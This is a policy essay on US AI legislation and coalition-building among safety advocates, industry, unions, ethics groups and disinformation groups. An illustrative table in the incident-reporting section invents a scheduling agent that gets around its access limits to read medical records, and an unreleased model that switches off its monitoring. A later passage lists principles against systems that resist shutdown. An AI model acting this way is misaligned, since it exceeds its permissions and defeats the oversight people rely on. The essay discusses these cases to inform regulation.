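Ball published a draft federal law in early October 2025, which Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* explains. Companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies whose language models have many users would have to publish a model specification, a document describing how they intend the model to behave, along with any changes they make for children.

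The two thresholds cover different firms. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users for the second duty but too small a research budget for the first. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, so only the first duty would apply to it.

In return, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or mandatory disclosure for three years. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, called this a "national learning period". States could still decide how therapists or schools use AI and which systems their own agencies buy. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply to AI, as would the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people can sue.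 The companies' duties would remain after the ban ended.

Ball conceded, crediting the lawyer Charlie Bullock, that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that no such agreement exists for AI. He still wanted the pause because he thought dozens of hasty state laws would do more harm than a short delay.

Leicht supported the exchange but thought Ball offered too little, because California had just enacted similar transparency rules and safety advocates would not endanger their alliances to get them a second time. He thought a deal would need at least light testing of models before release, or some basic regulation of the companies that build them. In return, safety advocates would have to keep the other groups' demands out of the bill and accept preemption that reached beyond frontier safety. Unlike an omnibus bill, which includes a clause for each partner, this bill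 would give the other groups nothing and block some of the state laws they hoped to pass.

| | Would gain | Would give up |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety advocates** | Binding federal rules on frontier models | The chance of stronger state laws on subjects the deal covers; much of their partners' trust |
| **Accelerationists and AI companies** | Relief from many differing state laws | Their freedom from federal safety rules |
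| **Labour, ethics and child-safety groups** | Nothing directly; perhaps separate federal bills | State laws in the preempted areas, without having agreed to the trade |

Leicht wanted the deal before the midterm elections of November 2026. He believed that accelerationists were as powerful in public as they would be for some time, because their influence in the Republican Party rests on expertise and donations and they bring few voters. Such a group does well while the public ignores its subject, but has to fight other parts of its own coalition once voters worry about jobs or electricity prices. Accelerationists therefore also had a reason to settle early.

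That November, Leicht wrote that waiting for a friendlier Congress, as safety advocates were tempted to do, could stop the industry from getting preemption but was a poor way to get safety laws. He pointed out that the new Congress would not sit until 3 January 2027, several generations of AI models later, and that a bill with only Democratic support would probably fail in the Senate anyway. He also expected the campaign to make AI more partisan.

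Leicht suggested that the talks begin in private. Organisations with close partners could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. *A Coalition For The Future* reports that few of the people he met at The Curve, a largely invitation-based AI conference in Berkeley, would have refused such a deal if they had been able to enact it, though many still distrusted one another after the fight over SB 1047. People who attend a conference to meet their opponents are probably more willing to compromise than the organisations they come from.

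### Would industry keep its side?

SB 1047 was a narrow bill, and its supporters already regarded it as a compromise. It covered only the most expensive models, and its sponsors had also responded to complaints that an early draft was vague about when a model had caused a disaster, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2025), which defended the bill on these grounds. Large parts of the industry still fought it "with all their might" in 2024, in the words of the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Safety advocates may therefore wonder why they should give up their allies for another narrow bill.

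Leicht replies that the industry's position has worsened, so it has more reason to compromise. He noted that accelerationists eventually accepted SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants states to pass matching frontier safety laws until Congress sets a national standard, as its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* explains. But Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, as its first target. Most people in the debate considered the act moderate. Leicht called the choice of Bores puzzling and admitted that it had damaged trust.

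These events show that large companies will tolerate disclosure requirements, but not that they would accept testing before release, which Leicht considered close to the minimum for a worthwhile deal. The deal industry would be most likely to sign is therefore close to Ball's version, which Leicht expected to be too weak to persuade safety advocates to risk their alliances.

### The cost to the partners

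Hashim objected mainly that the deal would betray the groups that had just helped defeat the moratorium. It would confirm the suspicion that safety advocates secretly side with industry, and future partners would remember the betrayal. Leicht answered that loyalty alone does not get laws passed, and that Congress could handle some of the partners' concerns, such as child safety, in separate bills.

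Leicht and Hashim both expect other worries about AI to overshadow frontier safety. Leicht concludes that safety advocates should trade their support while it is still valuable, and Hashim that they will need allies in every later fight. Much depends on what help these allies would give. Unions might well help block a bad law, as they did with the moratorium, even if they would never risk a bill of their own for a safety clause. Safety advocates would need that kind of help after a deal if the industry asked Congress for more preemption or weaker duties.

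Hashim proposed a smaller exchange. Congress would set transparency rules, give CAISI a firm legal basis and perhaps require testing, while preempting state laws only on those subjects. The coalition partners would lose nothing, but industry would gain much less, because state laws on discrimination, pricing and chatbots would keep multiplying.

The quiet talks Leicht prefers also keep the people who would lose state protections from objecting in time. In April 2026, in *Seductive Salience*, he wrote that this worry "keeps me up, too". His defence was that elected representatives may work out a solution first and let voters judge the result. Much ordinary legislation passes this way, but the defence is weaker for a plan in which organisations hide their support from their own allies.

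### Can two small groups make a deal last?

A moratorium could not get even 50 votes in the Senate in 2025, and Hashim expected later attempts to need 60. He expected Democrats to demand exemptions, first for child safety and then for other subjects, and each exemption to lose some Republican votes. He saw no version that could keep a majority. Leicht acknowledged that the deal might fail, but he thought its supporters could win over a few members by adding their favourite causes, and that even a failed attempt would improve relations between the camps. But adding causes to win votes would start to turn the deal into the kind of Christmas tree bill he warned against.

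Even after the law passed, a later Congress could renew the preemption and repeal the safety rules, or an agency could neglect to enforce them. If Leicht is right that both camps are losing influence, neither could do much to hold the other to its promises. Ball's three-year limit would help, because the industry would have to come back to Congress for an extension and safety advocates could ask for something in return.

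The industry could also get preemption by making a deal with groups other than safety advocates. A White House framework for federal legislation combined preemption with measures on child safety and data centres but left out biological risk and loss of control, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. In June 2026 officials were testing support for another package, in which the industry would accept rules on children's online safety and digital likenesses in exchange for preemption. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) opposed that package on free-speech grounds. Both plans fit Leicht's view that safety advocates are easy to leave out. They also undercut his remedy, because accelerationists who can trade with more popular groups need safety advocates less.

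A federal draft that resembled his exchange, the Great American AI Act, also appeared in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance because it would preempt so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, likewise praised its attention to catastrophic risk but rejected the trade. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said in a report carried by ArcaMax. Neither man objected to a deal in principle, but both thought this one would preempt too much for the protection it offered.

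### What the argument predicts

Replying to Wiblin, Ball predicted that separate bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency would lead to sensible laws, and that a broad alliance would turn AI safety into a general campaign against AI. Leicht made more predictions, most of which are specific enough to check.

| Leicht's forecast | When he made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
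| Public concern grows around jobs and children, and frontier risk stays in the background | October 2025 | Voters or candidates give catastrophic risk similar weight |
| Groups that united against the moratorium split over what to enact | October 2025 | They agree on a bill with binding frontier rules |
| Partners let safety clauses go in the final bargaining | October 2025 | Partners delay or risk their own bill to keep such a clause |
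| Industry money removes frontier clauses from popular bills that it can't defeat | October 2025 | A broad bill passes against industry opposition with those clauses intact |
| Frontier rules become harder to pass after the midterms | October 2025 | The next Congress passes stronger rules than were on offer in 2025 |
| Congress does little on AI before the midterms, then has a brief chance to act before the presidential primaries begin in late 2027 | January 2026 | A major AI law passes before the midterms, or Congress remains inactive in 2027 |
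| Alex Bores loses his primary for Congress | January 2026 | He wins |

By April 2026 Leicht thought the split among the moratorium's opponents had begun. Events that month fit his forecast about public concern less well. He had seen no obvious way for frontier safety to gain political attention, but a new model's capabilities drew attention to it, at least within the government. Bullock described a remarkable change in how officials talked about AI after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its abilities in cyberattacks that month. Leicht's argument, however, is mainly about pressure from voters, which attention from officials doesn't show.

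Leicht's January forecast also weakens the case for hurry. In October he had wanted a deal before the midterms because he thought the opportunities would shrink afterwards. In January he expected the best opportunity to come just after them, and he repeated this in the summer of 2026 in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. If members of both parties feel they must pass something in 2027, safety advocates who kept their allies would have lost less by waiting than he first supposed. The forecast about Bores is the least informative of his forecasts. He based it on the number of candidates in the race, and warned that the result would be weak evidence about AI either way.

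## The case for cooperating issue by issue

Safety advocates can join unions or ethics groups on measures both sides want and work separately on everything else, so they do not have to choose one permanent set of allies. Writers on AI policy recommended this years before SB 1047. Some want a united front on a few policies, while others want safety organisations to spread out across politics and disagree with one another in public.

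### One policy, different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a particular policy without having to agree on the reasons for it. One person might want rules against AI disinformation to protect the next election, while another might want them because a public that cannot agree on facts would cope badly with a later catastrophe. Stix and Maas credit agreements of this kind with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

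In vote trading, by contrast, a group supports a provision it cares little about in return for help with another. Under an incompletely theorised agreement, every group wants the same provision, so an opponent can't split them by offering to cut a part that only one of them values. That would avoid the problem Leicht saw in adding a frontier clause to a child-safety bill.

Stix and Maas recommend such an agreement under two conditions. The parties must be unlikely to settle their underlying dispute soon, because either no decisive evidence is coming or they lack the time to argue it through. They must also share urgent practical problems. Stix and Maas admit that they take AI's urgency for granted and that others might not.

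They support their case with three episodes from the history of technology. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of nanotechnology, and researchers missed a chance to push together for its responsible development. By contrast, the biologists and lawyers who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, and their openness informed the political debate. From the 1950s, natural and social scientists also campaigned together against anti-ballistic missile systems. They prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by keeping to concrete goals and winning over American officials and Soviet colleagues.

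These were communities of experts whose influence came from their knowledge. A union leader also has to answer to members who expect results in return for their dues. The missile scientists came closest to running a political campaign, but they were united by opposition to a weapon, much as AI groups were united by opposition to the moratorium in 2025. None of the three episodes shows groups with different aims staying allied while legislators draft a law.

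Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements can fail. If AI or its effects change, an agreement can break down at a point nobody had foreseen. Groups that had jointly won a testing agency, for instance, might split when it had to choose between testing hiring software and testing for biological weapons. A quick agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The parties may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" when they needed to agree on a certification scheme with named tests. Drafting a bill exposes some of these differences, though legislators can write a vague term into law and leave an agency to interpret it.

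### What the camps disagree about

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels people often use to explain the quarrel between ethics groups and safety advocates, "near-term" and "long-term", conflate four separate questions. These are how advanced the AI systems are (capabilities), how far in the future their effects lie (impacts), how well anyone understands those effects (certainty), and how large they are (extremity). Each is a matter of degree, and the answers can vary independently. For example, scoring software that exists today might entrench inequality for generations, so a near-term system could have a long-term impact.

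These choices reflect deeper disagreements. Some are moral, such as whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and whether the worst off should come first. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will advance, how severe a given harm would be, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not exist yet.

The labels can also hide what a dispute is about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey of experts to show that it was not close. But Bostrom's case did not depend on that. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about whether it was important, and possible, to do useful work on the risk now.

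This distinction matters for building alliances because evidence can change factual beliefs more easily than moral priorities. A demonstration that a model can help design a weapon might win over a union that had doubted this was possible, but it would do less to move one that already believed it and put its members' jobs first.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together on these questions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship of papers at twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from both fields and checked part of its work by hand. About 95 per cent of the papers did not engage with the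 other field in any depth. Only 59 connected the two fields' problems closely, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright.

Academics can support the same bill without ever writing a paper together. SAG-AFTRA and the SEIU backed SB 1047 without any shared research. But few people seem to know both fields well enough to draft a clause that serves both.

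Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe an arrangement called "compartmentalised coexistence", which resembles an omnibus bill. One group works on fairness, the other works on controlling advanced systems, and neither examines how the two fit together. They grant that this can help build broad coalitions, but warn that problems between the two fields are overlooked. They prefer "critical bridging", in which the groups define a shared problem together and state openly what they still disagree about. They concede that bridging could dilute regulation where the two sides' aims are incompatible.

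### Common ground in Washington

A month before Newsom's veto, the legal website Lawfare published *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024), which made a similar case for federal policy. Arnold and Toner, both then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that "doomers" and "ethicists" were attacking each other while technology companies lobbied against any regulation. Most of the dozens of AI bills introduced in Congress had made little progress.

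They proposed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

- More AI expertise in government, through higher salaries, faster hiring and better-funded agencies.
- Research into measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, since developers can pick whichever results suit them.
- Independent audits. Federal agencies could require certification for some of the AI systems they buy, and a public board could oversee the auditors, as one already does in financial accounting.
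- A public system for tracking AI incidents, with government money and powers of investigation.
- Disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management by companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety.
- Clear rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm.

Most of these policies would give the government information or the means to get it. That makes them easier to agree on than a ban or a licence, but it postpones some disagreements. Two groups can both support audits and later disagree about whether auditors should check an AI system for racial bias or for whether it helps people build weapons. Liability goes further, because it would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

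Interest in this common ground may also be uneven. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridged the two fields discussed public oversight, a theme that includes auditing and incident reporting. Only one of the 21 ethics papers that bridged the fields did. But seven of the 26 ethics papers that attacked the safety field also discussed oversight, so ethics researchers are not indifferent to it. These numbers are too small to support firmer conclusions.

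### An example: incident reporting

If a union, a civil-rights group and a safety group all wanted a law that makes companies report AI incidents, they would first have to agree on what an incident is.

The union would probably start with workplace harms. At an April 2026 event, Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, raised concerns about unfair automated management, threats to privacy and civil rights, and the use of AI without workers' consent or compensation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). She was arguing against federal preemption and did not propose a reporting rule, but her concerns suggest that a union would want employers to report, for example, a scheduling system that penalises people for taking sick leave.

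A civil-rights group would want to know about discrimination in hiring, lending or policing, with results broken down by race and sex. A safety group would want developers to report near misses as well as actual harm, including incidents inside the company, since ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations have complained that companies are not fully open about losing control of unreleased models. It would also need the technical cause of each incident. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), called for both the chain of events and a root-cause analysis.

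Existing definitions each cover part of this. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares several. One from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes violations of human rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, but counts only events that have already done damage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" but does not mention rights.

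A drafter could combine them in one clause that requires any company that builds or uses an AI system to report an event in which the system harmed someone, violated a legal right, or nearly did either. The company would have to describe what the system did, whom it affected and why the event happened. Four invented cases show what such a clause would cover.

| Event | Who would most want a report | Would the clause require one? |
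|---|---|---|
| **A scheduling agent gets around its access limits, reads staff medical records and cuts disabled workers' hours** | All three groups | Yes |
| **An unreleased model switches off its monitoring during an internal test** | Safety group | Only if "nearly" covers a test in which no one was close to being hurt |
| **Hiring software rejects Black applicants slightly more often over three years** | Civil-rights group | In principle, but the employer may never notice |
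| **Software that works as intended replaces 200 clerks** | Union | No, because nothing went wrong |

The hiring case is typical of a wider problem. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm enters a public database only if someone detects it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and passes the record on. Slow harms spread over many people are likely to go unrecorded, unlike sudden, dramatic harms to people with resources. The law would have to make employers publish regular statistics to expose the pattern in the hiring software, and require notice before automation to help the clerks. Both additions would turn the reporting bill into a small omnibus bill, with new duties for employers as well as AI developers.

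The groups might also disagree about who may read the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems in other fields allow confidential or anonymous reports to encourage people to come forward. A safety group might accept confidentiality to learn about near misses sooner. A civil-rights group would have more reason to insist on publication, because applicants who never learn that they were discriminated against can't sue over it.

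All three groups could still support the shared clause, and the scheduling case gives each of them a reason to. But the clause would help the union least, because union members could lose their jobs to software that never causes an incident, so the union would probably not campaign very hard for it.

### Different organisations for different allies

A safety group that cooperates issue by issue still has to choose which long-term relationships to build. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, thought no single organisation could build all the useful ones. To work with unions, it would have to sound sceptical of technology and take the left's side on labour policy. Security officials looking for help after an AI-enabled attack might distrust it for that reason.

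He therefore proposed that safety organisations specialise, with some allying with workers and others focusing on national security. Some would be openly Republican, which would give them access to party planning that bipartisan groups never get. Under this plan, one part of the movement could reasonably back an omnibus bill with labour groups, provided that the rest stays out of it.

Leicht wrote that safety organisations at the time shared a few funders, similar staff and much the same opinions, so outsiders treated them as one body. When the campaign for SB 1047 failed, groups that had not led it suffered too. He contrasted this with the climate movement, where some organisations with a distinct speciality escape the backlash against disruptive protests. He also wanted neutral experts and researchers to work separately from campaigners, because scientists lose authority when they appear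 to speak for a lobby.

This approach works only if outsiders believe the groups are independent. Leicht recommended that the groups disagree in public, even when doing so has drawbacks, and warned against faking disagreement. One reader replied that a small organisation could easily present itself as conservative while its staff kept their ties to the other side. If a journalist exposed this, though, every group in the movement would look like a front.

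By July 2026, Leicht saw a new reason for the plan. Employees of leading AI companies were about to become rich as their companies went public, and many wanted to spend money on AI policy. In *The Flood*, Leicht feared that all this money would pass through a handful of organisations committed to one strategy. His example was the Great American AI Act, the draft that combined frontier safety rules with preemption. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the SEIU among the draft's opponents, and leading safety groups rejected it too. Leicht thought the safety groups had little choice because most members of their alliance against the 2025 moratorium would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules. A separate organisation with no such ties could have considered the draft.

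Some groups already concentrate on one side of politics. In October 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter in which Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. In Leicht's scheme, someone else would make the case for safety to a conservative candidate.

The opposite strategy is to back the most promising route with one political committee and one plan. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation and think no Democrat can win without labour and child-safety groups, so they want safety money to support that alliance. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks it overrates what extra money can do. He argues that once a politician has a message that works and enough support to stick to it, further spending mostly provokes the other side to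 spend as well. He points to the primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher despite $19 million spent in his support. But Lasher was the favourite from the start, so the result is weak evidence of what the same money could do in a closer race.

Opponents can also play divided groups against each other. A company that wants preemption could make a deal with whichever safety group asks for least, then cite that group's support against the others. Common Sense Media's agreement with OpenAI had split child-safety campaigners in a similar way that January. Leicht accepts the risk of such fights because he thinks nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, so a united movement might pass the wrong one.

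That is a good reason to let organisations compete while they are still developing proposals, but legislators eventually have to vote on a single text. Leicht himself concludes that members of both parties must be able to defend AI safety to their own voters. To get a law passed, the rival organisations would have to ask for the same safety clause, whatever else they disagreed about. If the conservative group wanted secret tests by security agencies and the group allied with labour wanted public audits, each could win over senators who would then vote against the other's bill.

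## What labour, ethics and disinformation groups want from an alliance

An alliance also has to be worth joining for unions, ethics groups and disinformation groups. Their own AI programmes deal mostly with systems already in use. Each group would have to decide how much of its influence to use on frontier models and what to ask for in return.

### Labour

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, published its first general principles on AI in October 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight priorities, and collective bargaining comes first. Employers would negotiate with unions before introducing new technology. Workers losing their jobs to AI would get advance notice, retraining, income support and help finding other work. A person would have to review automated decisions about hiring, pay, scheduling, discipline and dismissal, and workers could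 appeal against them. Workers could also overrule an AI system on professional grounds without fear of retaliation, especially where lives are at stake.

Among its other priorities, the federation wants developers to get consent from artists and pay them before training models on their work. It wants unions to help run training programmes, and public agencies to negotiate with their staff before bringing in AI. It also wants a ban on systems that discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, and serious consequences for people who use deepfakes to undermine elections. The AFL-CIO could therefore assemble a fairly broad AI bill from its own list, without help from safety advocates.

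The rule on creative works would bind frontier developers, but it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Four other demands could help with safety:

- Protection for employees who report harm or misuse of AI. Engineers at AI companies are employees too, so this overlaps directly with the whistleblower rules in SB 1047.
- Liability, with heavy financial penalties, when AI harms workers or the public.
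- Tests before and during use. A rule about use would come too late for a model that becomes dangerous during training.
- A place for workers and unions in AI research that the government funds. Private companies pay for most frontier training, so this would have little effect on it.

None of the eight priorities includes a limit on training, a test of whether a model can help build weapons, or security against model theft. Some union leaders do use the safety movement's vocabulary. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which had supported SB 1047, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in the press release with which the AFL-CIO launched the principles. But she was endorsing the same eight priorities. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, described labour's agenda in more everyday terms at a union summit in 2026,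 calling for rules against bathroom surveillance, data theft, discrimination and being "fire[d] by app" (Weykamp 2026, in *Punching In*).

In late April 2026, the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups sent Congress a letter, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour-market data, and urged a new House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who know labour policy. Their clearest demand was that federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed. They did not repeat the AFL-CIO's demands on bargaining, notice or retraining, and they asked for nothing specific on frontier models.

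Two groups that work on frontier safety, ARI and Encode, signed the letter anyway. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk from AI, added its name after the letter went to Congress. In 2024 unions had supported a safety bill that contained nothing on their main concerns, and now safety groups were doing the same for labour. Neither side had to risk a bill of its own, but organisations learn from such favours whether they can rely on each other.

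Labour also has other potential partners. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked the White House to follow the AFL-CIO's principles, especially those on bargaining, notice, retraining and human judgement, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*. In March 2026, the Trump administration proposed a framework for federal legislation that would protect workers' names, images and likenesses. Union leaders objected to its preemption of state laws and to faster permits for data centres, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) noted that the likeness provision could help unions in negotiations. A performers' union might therefore get what it most wants from a deal that excludes frontier safety.

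### Ethics groups and the distraction argument

Some ethics researchers have a more basic objection to an alliance, arguing that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. This argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training the most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

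Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues answered the letter within days in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). *Stochastic Parrots* was their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They said AI companies were already doing harm by exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its warnings about powerful digital minds overshadowed these proposals. They traced those warnings to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores present harm.

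Their complaint was partly about blame. They wrote that harm from AI follows from the choices of the people and companies that deploy it. If the public pictures a machine escaping human control, it may stop asking who chose to build the machine, whose data went into it and who profits.

Other critics argued that the warnings suit the industry. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They accused corporate laboratories of using research that only looks scientific to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) added that such talk makes the technology look powerful and lets executives and technologists dominate the debate over regulating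 it.

Critics also worry about fairness, which Roytburg and Miller summarise as "deferred justice": marginalised people must wait for equal treatment until someone has dealt with a speculative future risk. A safety advocate could accept every factual claim about present discrimination and still prioritise preventing extinction because it would kill everyone. The critics reject that ranking, and no test of an AI system would settle the disagreement.

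The claim about industry has held up less well than the others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But when California proposed a law based on catastrophic risk a year later, OpenAI and Google opposed it. The critics could still be right that companies gain investors and prestige from sounding dangerous, even if they are wrong about regulation.

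Some critics who reject talk of extinction also oppose frontier models. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that a general system cannot be properly tested for safety, as a bridge or a drug can, because it has no defined purpose. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. To people who hold this view, a law like SB 1047 could look like official approval for a project that companies should abandon. Their position is closer in practice to a ban on superintelligence than to a testing regime, though their reasons are very different from those of the ban's supporters.

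The 2023 statement also contains demands that safety advocates could support. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues wanted developers to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and be accountable for what their products generate. Liability and disclosure would give outsiders some influence over frontier developers. Publishing model designs is harder to reconcile with safety, because details that help an independent critic could also help someone copy a dangerous model.

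### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans and hypotheses before seeing the data. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different risks.

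Participants in the experiments were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that more worry about one danger means less about another.

Someone can report being very worried about both biased hiring software and biological weapons, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a committee can't hold hearings on both in the same hour. Reading a few headlines is also unlike being lobbied for years. A more direct test of the critics' claim would ask foundation staff or legislative aides to divide a fixed budget or a short agenda, with and without warnings about extinction.

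Publication and legislative records offer some indirect evidence on whether safety work crowds out ethics work. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 purely ethics papers and 2,874 purely safety papers at the conferences they studied between 2020 and 2025. Safety had not overwhelmed ethics there, but nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety had attracted less funding. California legislators considered SB 1047 in 2024 and still sent the governor dozens of other AI bills. The ethics groups' bill, AB 2930, failed, but KQED's account of its withdrawal gives no sign that SB 1047 was the cause. Congress passes far fewer AI laws than California, so a frontier bill there is more likely to displace another bill.

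An omnibus bill would appeal to ethics groups if the problem is a lack of legislative time, because a rule on hiring software would come to a vote whenever the frontier rules did. The rule might still get little attention, as Dean Ball thought most of SB 1047 had. Ethics groups that believe the distraction argument would have good reason to expect this, and to ask for a separate bill or a promise that their clause would survive the final bargaining.

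### Disinformation groups and the parties

Disinformation groups seek rules that apply to different people and companies. A labelling rule makes a campaign disclose that it used AI in an advertisement. A ban on deceptive deepfakes, which usually applies in the weeks before an election, makes anyone who distributes one liable. A platform rule makes social media companies label or remove such material. A watermarking rule applies to the companies whose models produce it.

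Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission in 2023 to apply an existing law against fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes of candidates. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule but said the existing law applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Public Citizen and its allies have had more success in the states, more than 20 of which have passed laws on election deepfakes.

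Republicans have supported some of these laws. Texas banned certain deepfake videos before elections in 2019, and Florida required disclaimers on some political advertisements made with AI in 2024. Republicans co-sponsored two of the main bills in the United States Senate, one on deceptive deepfakes of candidates and the other on labels for political advertisements. But Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, opposed both in committee in 2024 because he thought they would restrict political speech. A third bill, which only gave election officials guidance on AI, passed the committee without dissent.

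The parties divide most sharply when a rule requires someone to decide which political claims are false. Many Democrats see misinformation as a threat to elections, while many Republicans believe that officials and technology companies have used the word as an excuse to suppress conservative opinions. President Trump made this accusation official policy on his first day back in office with an executive order against federal censorship. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. A federal judge has also struck down two of California's 2024 laws on election content, so similar clauses carry legal as well as political risk.

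Regulating deepfakes is less divisive when the subject is not politics. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, passed Congress almost unanimously. A broad alliance might therefore include a clause on sexual deepfakes without losing much political support. But that clause would not give groups such as the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy the election rules they campaign for. If safety advocates agreed to those rules as well, they could lose Republicans who would otherwise vote for testing frontier models.

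### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. The guests, who included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They agreed on a list of principles, which the Future of Life Institute released in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

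Its 33 principles include some of the strongest demands of the safety movement. Companies could not develop superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that they could do it safely. They could not design AI systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist being shut down. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development if it was unclear whether people could control them. SB 1047 would have allowed companies to train such models as long as they took precautions.

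The signatories also oppose AI monopolies, legal personhood for AI, and chatbots that make children emotionally dependent on them. They want labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work, liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm.

The organisations that signed come from every part of the prospective alliance:

- Labour: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA.
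- Groups that work on disinformation: Public Citizen, Common Cause and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy.
- Safety advocates: the Future of Life Institute, Encode, ControlAI and PauseAI.
- Conservative and religious groups: the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

The position of ethics groups is less clear. The Center for AI and Digital Policy signed the declaration, as did Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, in her own name. The organisations listed do not include the Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute or the SEIU, a union that had backed SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the New Orleans meeting, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), includes employees of the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage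 Foundation on its guest list, but neither organisation signed.

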